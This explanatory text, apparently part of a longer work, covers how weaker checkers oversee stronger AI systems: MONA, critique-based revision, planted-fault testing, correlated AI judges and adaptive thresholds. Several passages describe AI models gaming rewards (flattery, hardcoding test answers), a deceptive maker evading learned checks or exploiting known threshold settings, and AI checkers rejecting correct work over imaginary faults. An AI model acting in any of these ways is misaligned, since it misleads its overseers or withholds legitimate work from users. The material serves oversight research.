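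MONA does not stop one-step tricks, such as flattering the user or writing code that contains the expected test answers. The model can also earn approval by making a step look more useful than it is, so the overseer has to be able to judge individual steps. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect cheating and correct the reward. They intended it for systems whose cheating people could no longer detect.

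The overseer in the Camera Dropbox result had perfect foresight. Heath replaced it with simple models that learned to predict whether a step belonged to good or bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, since an agent that rarely succeeds has few chances to cheat. Heath also used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so longer training might have produced better performance or more cheating.

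### Giving criticism instead of a verdict

A weak checker may give useful advice even when it cannot judge the work. For example, a reader who cannot tell whether a proof is right may still notice that it skips a case. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weaker model criticise the answer, and the strong model revise it. The strong model makes the final decision, so bad advice does harm only if the strong model follows it.

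On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, the weaker model alone solved 40.0% at the first attempt and the stronger one 71.7%. With the weaker model's criticism, the stronger one solved 75.0%, or two more problems. On difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0%. The gain was much larger on an instruction-following test, where the score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

Jin and colleagues did not test revision without criticism, so part of these gains may have come from the chance to revise. To test bad criticism, they reused a comment that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where one was available. They gave the strong model 16 attempts at each question and counted a success if any attempt was right. On the instruction test, the success rate was 77.8% without criticism, 88.0% with the bad comments and 90.8% with ordinary ones, so most of the improvement did not depend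 on good advice. On the science questions, the corresponding rates were 83.8%, 83.3% and 90.4%, which is better evidence that the content of the criticism matters.

Jin and colleagues also used criticism in training. They kept a comment only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. They then trained the strong model to respond without the comment as it would have responded with it. The weak model does not score answers in this method, so the strong model cannot earn reward by making its answers look good to the weak model.

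Average accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still close to that level at the end of training. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but ended at 39.3%. The peak overstates the gain unless a developer can reliably choose when to stop training.

The method also needs known answers to decide which comments to keep. Without them, a developer would need another check to judge the revised answers. If that check accepted polished but wrong answers, training would keep the comments that led to them, and the strong model would learn to make the same mistakes without being prompted.

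## Measuring the checker and moving the threshold

Many training methods need problems with known answers, and so does anyone who wants to find out how good a checker is. The break-even calculations took for granted s and f, the shares of good and bad work that a check passes. In practice somebody has to measure them:

1. Mix work known to be good and work known to be bad into the ordinary submissions, without telling the checker which is which.
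2. Count how much of each kind the checker passes, and work out how far chance could have affected the counts.
3. Compare the result with simply accepting everything.
4. Set the threshold from the measured rates and the costs of the two errors.
5. Repeat the test when the maker changes.

A checker that can't write test cases at the maker's level can still collect them. Old submissions whose faults were found later can serve as bad cases, and work that has a machine-checked proof or years of heavy use can serve as good ones. People can also break good work on purpose. For example, the Node.js maintainers could remove a permission check from sound code and send the change to reviewers who have agreed to occasional tests. Somebody then has to keep a list of the planted faults and remove any that the reviewers approve.

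Planted faults should be rare, as in Anthropic's experiment, which hid one dangerous command among routine permission prompts. If half of the test cases are bad, reviewers may become more suspicious and do better than they would on an ordinary day.

Testing the checker on a new version of the maker requires new bad cases, preferably that version's own mistakes, because a stronger AI model's errors tend to be harder to spot.

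### How many test cases are enough

Suppose a checker passes 45 of 50 good test cases and 15 of 50 bad ones. Its pass rates seem to be 90% and 30%, as in the running example, but the 95% confidence intervals run from 79% to 96% for good work and from 19% to 44% for bad. If 95% of submissions are good, the odds that work that passes is good could be between about 34 and 95. (Combining the extremes of both intervals slightly exaggerates the range.) At H/B = 50, the test therefore doesn't settle whether to accept work that passes. With 1,000 cases of each kind and the same rates, the range would shrink to between 51 and 64, and the checker should accept it.

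Rare misses take many more cases to measure. A checker that catches all 100 planted faults could still have a miss rate of about 3%, because at that rate it would have a 4.8% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of catching them all. In general, catching n planted faults without a miss rules out only miss rates above about 3/n.

A hundred planted faults may be enough to test a checker when the stakes are moderate. At H/B = 100, a check that passes 90% of good work is worth relying on if it passes less than 17% of bad work. At H/B = 1,000,000, the same check is worth relying on only if it passes no more than one bad submission in 58,000, and showing that would take about 175,000 planted faults without a miss. No human reviewer will read that many, so planted faults can't justify relying on a human reviewer at those stakes.

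The test also gives an estimate of the base rate, the share of submissions that are good. If the checker passes 90% of good planted cases, 30% of bad ones and 87% of ordinary submissions, the estimated base rate is (0.87 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 95%. This works only if the planted cases are as hard to judge as the real ones.

### Doing better than no checker

Checkers who work hard can still do no better than accepting every answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated which of two possible answers was right. They then saw the answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and learned that the model was usually but not always correct. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI, they gave a final estimate. Half of them also received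 GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

Participants' final answers were right 74% of the time without the suggestions and 73% with them. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. Someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers unread would have done about as well and saved some 16 hours of research.

On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Many took the lack of contradiction as support. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

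A search that finds no error is some evidence that an answer is right, but not much if such searches usually miss errors. Suppose 20 minutes of research would expose one wrong answer in five and never cast doubt on a right one. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1/0.8 = 1.25, which should raise a reader's confidence from 75% to only 79%.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they didn't talk to the model. They may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That policy can beat both the person and the model, but it cannot catch a mistake on a question the person couldn't have answered, and it helps less as the model improves.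 A checker should therefore have to beat that policy too. The freelancers were not experts, and Recchia and colleagues caution that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate methods such as debate.

### When a longer explanation leads to more refusals

Error rates can depend on how the maker presents the work, so test cases should look like real submissions. Chen and colleagues showed this effect with five AI models and 19 tasks about choosing a restaurant. In one task, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The checker sees four restaurants and seven excerpts from customer reviews, and must accept or reject another AI's recommendation.

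Each task had a correct recommendation and one with a planted error, which recommended a restaurant that failed exactly one requirement. Some recommendations came with no account of how the maker had reached them, and others came with one of three increasingly elaborate accounts. The most elaborate included a claim that the maker had re-examined the requirement that the bad restaurant failed. The researchers also varied whether each review was labelled with the restaurant's name. They ran every combination three times and analysed 4,551 judgments.

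Together, the models caught more than 99% of the planted errors, whichever account they saw, but they also rejected too much correct work. Without labels on the reviews, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of correct recommendations that came with no account and 96% of those with the most elaborate one. At the 96% rate, its rejections are almost worthless as evidence, because even if it rejected every bad recommendation, a rejection would multiply the odds that the work is bad by only 1/0.96, or about 1.04. The false rejection rates of two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

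Qwen's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so escalating its low-confidence verdicts would not have helped. Confidence was more useful with Google's Gemma 3 27B, where it was 15.7 points lower when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation.

Labels fixed part of the problem. Without them, about 60% of false rejections included the objection that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. This objection disappeared once labels were added, and Qwen's false rejection rate for the most elaborate account fell from 96% to 65%. But its rate still rose with the length of the account, starting from 25%. Models often treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one that the restaurant failed.

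Chen and colleagues calculate that if half of the recommendations are bad, adding a detailed account is worthwhile only when a missed error is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false rejection. By the same arithmetic, if only 5% were bad, a missed error would have to be at least about 285 times as harmful.

The study always showed the checker the review that exposed the error, so the high detection rate may not hold when a checker has to search for the fault and a detailed account could distract it. An outmatched checker is more likely to face hidden faults of this kind.

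### Right refusals for wrong reasons

In 98% of their correct refusals, the models in that study named the requirement the restaurant had actually failed. Checking the reason matters because counting refusals alone would also credit a checker that rejected a dangerous program over its variable names.

Suppose a checker finds the real fault in half of bad submissions and also rejects 40% of all work, good or bad, over imaginary faults. It will refuse 70% of bad work and 40% of good work. If someone cuts the rejections over imaginary faults to 5% of all work, the checker will refuse only 52.5% of bad work. Passing still doubles the odds that the work is good (0.6/0.3 before and 0.95/0.475 after), even though the checker seems less able. The imaginary faults added nothing to the evidence and made the project lose a lot of good work.

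A wrong reason for rejection also misleads an honest maker, who may fix a fault that isn't there and resubmit the work with the real one still in it.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides test sets that measure separately whether a model can tell that a solution is flawed and whether it can then identify the error. The sets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, and most of the flawed solutions come with an expert's note on where or how they go wrong. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling whether a solution was flawed but worse at identifying the error.

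The hardest set contained arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for a bad reason. The best model identified the flaw 40% of the time, and human programmers did so 26% of the time. Such low agreement suggests that experts can reasonably describe a flaw in different ways, so someone should review mismatches before counting them as failures.

Recchia and colleagues argue that if an oversight method gives right verdicts without finding the real errors, nobody can be confident that it will keep working on harder problems. They also acknowledge that planted flaws are somewhat artificial. A deceptive maker might introduce different flaws, and a checker that has learned to recognise the usual planted ones could miss them.

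### Adding a second reviewer

If one checker is not good enough, a team can add another. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares organisations where two people must both approve a project with organisations where either can. If each person independently approves a project with probability p, it passes with probability p² when both must approve and p(2 − p) when either can. The table applies these formulas to reviewers who each pass 90% of good work and 30% of bad work. The losses are for 1,000 submissions, 950 of them good, with B set at 1.

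| Who must accept | Good work passed | Bad work passed | Passing multiplies the odds by | Loss at H/B = 5 | Loss at H/B = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two reviewers | 99% | 51% | 1.9 | 137 | 1,285 |
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% | 3 | 170 | 845 |
| Both reviewers | 81% | 9% | 9 | 203 | 406 |

Leaving aside the reviewers' time, it is best to require both approvals when H/B is above about 8 and to let either reviewer accept when it is lower. A single reviewer is never the best choice here, because the loss with one is always halfway between the losses under the other two rules. Sah and Stiglitz also found that the better the mix of projects, the stronger the case for letting either person approve.

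The ninefold increase in the odds depends on the reviewers making independent mistakes. If the second reviewer passes exactly what the first passes, the odds only triple, as they would with one reviewer. If the two judge good work independently, but the second passes 80% of the bad work that the first passed, together they pass 81% of good work and 24% of bad work. Passing both reviews then multiplies the odds by only 3.4, and the second reviewer is worth having only if H/B is above 28.5.

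AI checkers often share mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the mistakes of 130 language models overlapped on multiple-choice questions, beyond what chance would produce at their level of accuracy. The overlap was larger among more capable models, even when they came from different developers. AI judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled the judges' own, after allowing for accuracy. The models are now old, and the study didn't establish what causes the similarity, but newer work also finds a lot of overlap.

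*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the panel's majority vote. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people disagreed about many of the pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible.

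Adding AI judges can still help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judges was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but outperformed each of its members. Judges from different model families shared fewer errors than judges from the same family, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding one with a new prompt. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that switching families did not eliminate shared errors.

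A project can use the same planted faults to measure how often two checkers miss the same ones. If each checker misses 30 faults out of 100, they should have about 9 misses in common by chance. If they have 24 in common, the second check mostly repeats the first. A second check that uses different information, such as one that runs a program instead of reading it, is more likely to catch what the first one missed.

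### Adjusting the threshold between tests

Planted cases measure a checker only at the time of the test. Afterwards, the checker can keep adjusting its threshold as results come in. Kiyani and colleagues do this for their two-threshold policy, in which a cheap check settles the clear cases and a reliable check settles the rest. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The user sets a target for each error rate, such as 15%.
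2. The algorithm sends all middling answers to the reliable check, plus a small random sample of the answers it would otherwise accept or refuse.
3. If the reliable check shows that an answer above the upper threshold is bad, the algorithm raises that threshold. If a bad answer scored below the upper threshold, the algorithm lowers the threshold slightly.
4. It adjusts the lower threshold in a similar way, using good answers.

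The random audits keep the algorithm from getting stuck. Without them, if the upper threshold drifted so low that the policy accepted nearly everything, few answers would reach the reliable check, and nobody would discover the bad ones. Because audits are rare, the algorithm scales up the correction from each one. If one accepted answer in ten gets an audit, it multiplies the correction by ten. With a target of 15% and a step size of 0.002, an audit that exposes a bad answer raises the threshold by 0.002 × 0.85 × 10 = 0.017. A bad answer with a middling score lowers it by 0.002 × 0.15 = 0.0003.

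In tests on Sudoku and mathematics problems, both error rates settled near the 15% target. The targets also let the user trade accuracy for fewer reliable checks. Loosening both targets from 1% to 10% cut reliable checks per Sudoku from 2.87 to 1.24, but also lowered the share of puzzles solved from 43.1% to 39.0%.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the error rates approach the targets or fall below them, however the answers arrive and no matter how poor the weaker check is. But the guarantee takes many answers to become useful. With the settings above and 95% confidence, after 10,000 bad answers it would limit false acceptances only to about 30%, twice the target. The targets are also averages, so a policy could meet the 15% target while accepting 5% of bad answers to easy problems and 45% of those to hard ones, if three-quarters of the bad answers were to easy problems.

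### Learning from harm

Some checkers have no reliable check to call on, but they do find out what happened after each decision. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, propose a simple rule for such cases. Suppose a checker accepts work if its estimated chance of being bad is below λ, so a higher λ makes the checker bolder. After each decision, the checker observes the harm ℓ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and changes λ to

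λ + η(ε − ℓ),

where ε is the average harm it is willing to tolerate and η is the step size. The table follows five submissions with ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05.

| Submission | λ before | Estimated chance it is bad | Decision | Harm | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.04 | Accept | 0 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.20 | Refuse | 0 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.08 | Accept | 1 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 0.08 | Refuse | 0 | 0.070 |
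| 5 | 0.070 | 0.03 | Accept | 0 | 0.075 |

The third and fourth submissions look equally risky, but the checker refuses the fourth because the third did harm.

Adding up the changes to λ shows that the average harm over T decisions is exactly ε + (first λ − last λ)/(ηT). In the table, this is 0.1 + 0.025/0.25 = 0.2, or one harmful decision in five. The average can stay well above the target only if λ keeps falling. But at λ = 0 the checker refuses everything, so if refusing is safe, no more harm occurs and λ stops falling. With these settings, the average harm can exceed the target by at most 3/T, which is 0.03 after 100 decisions and 0.003 after 1,000. This holds even if the estimates are useless, although the checker may then refuse much good work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the same kind of rule to AI agents, with a cautious default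 action as the fallback.

The rule works only if somebody notices the harm. Otherwise the checker records zero harm and accepts work more readily, as it would have after each xz release that contained the undiscovered backdoor. Refusing must also be safe, at least after a few steps. If refusing causes harm, as when it leaves a security hole unrepaired, lowering λ does not stop that harm.

Even when both conditions hold, the rule limits only the average. A maker who knows the settings could indefinitely get one harmful submission accepted for every nine harmless ones. The average also includes refused work, so if the checker refuses half of all submissions, up to a fifth of those it accepts could be harmful without exceeding the target.

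For the same reason, the rule cannot protect against a single irreversible harm. Suppose a checker makes 999 harmless decisions and then lets an agent delete the only copy of a hospital's records. Its average harm is 0.001, a hundredth of the target, and lowering λ afterward does not restore the records. The checker therefore has to decide how to handle such actions before the first one arrives.
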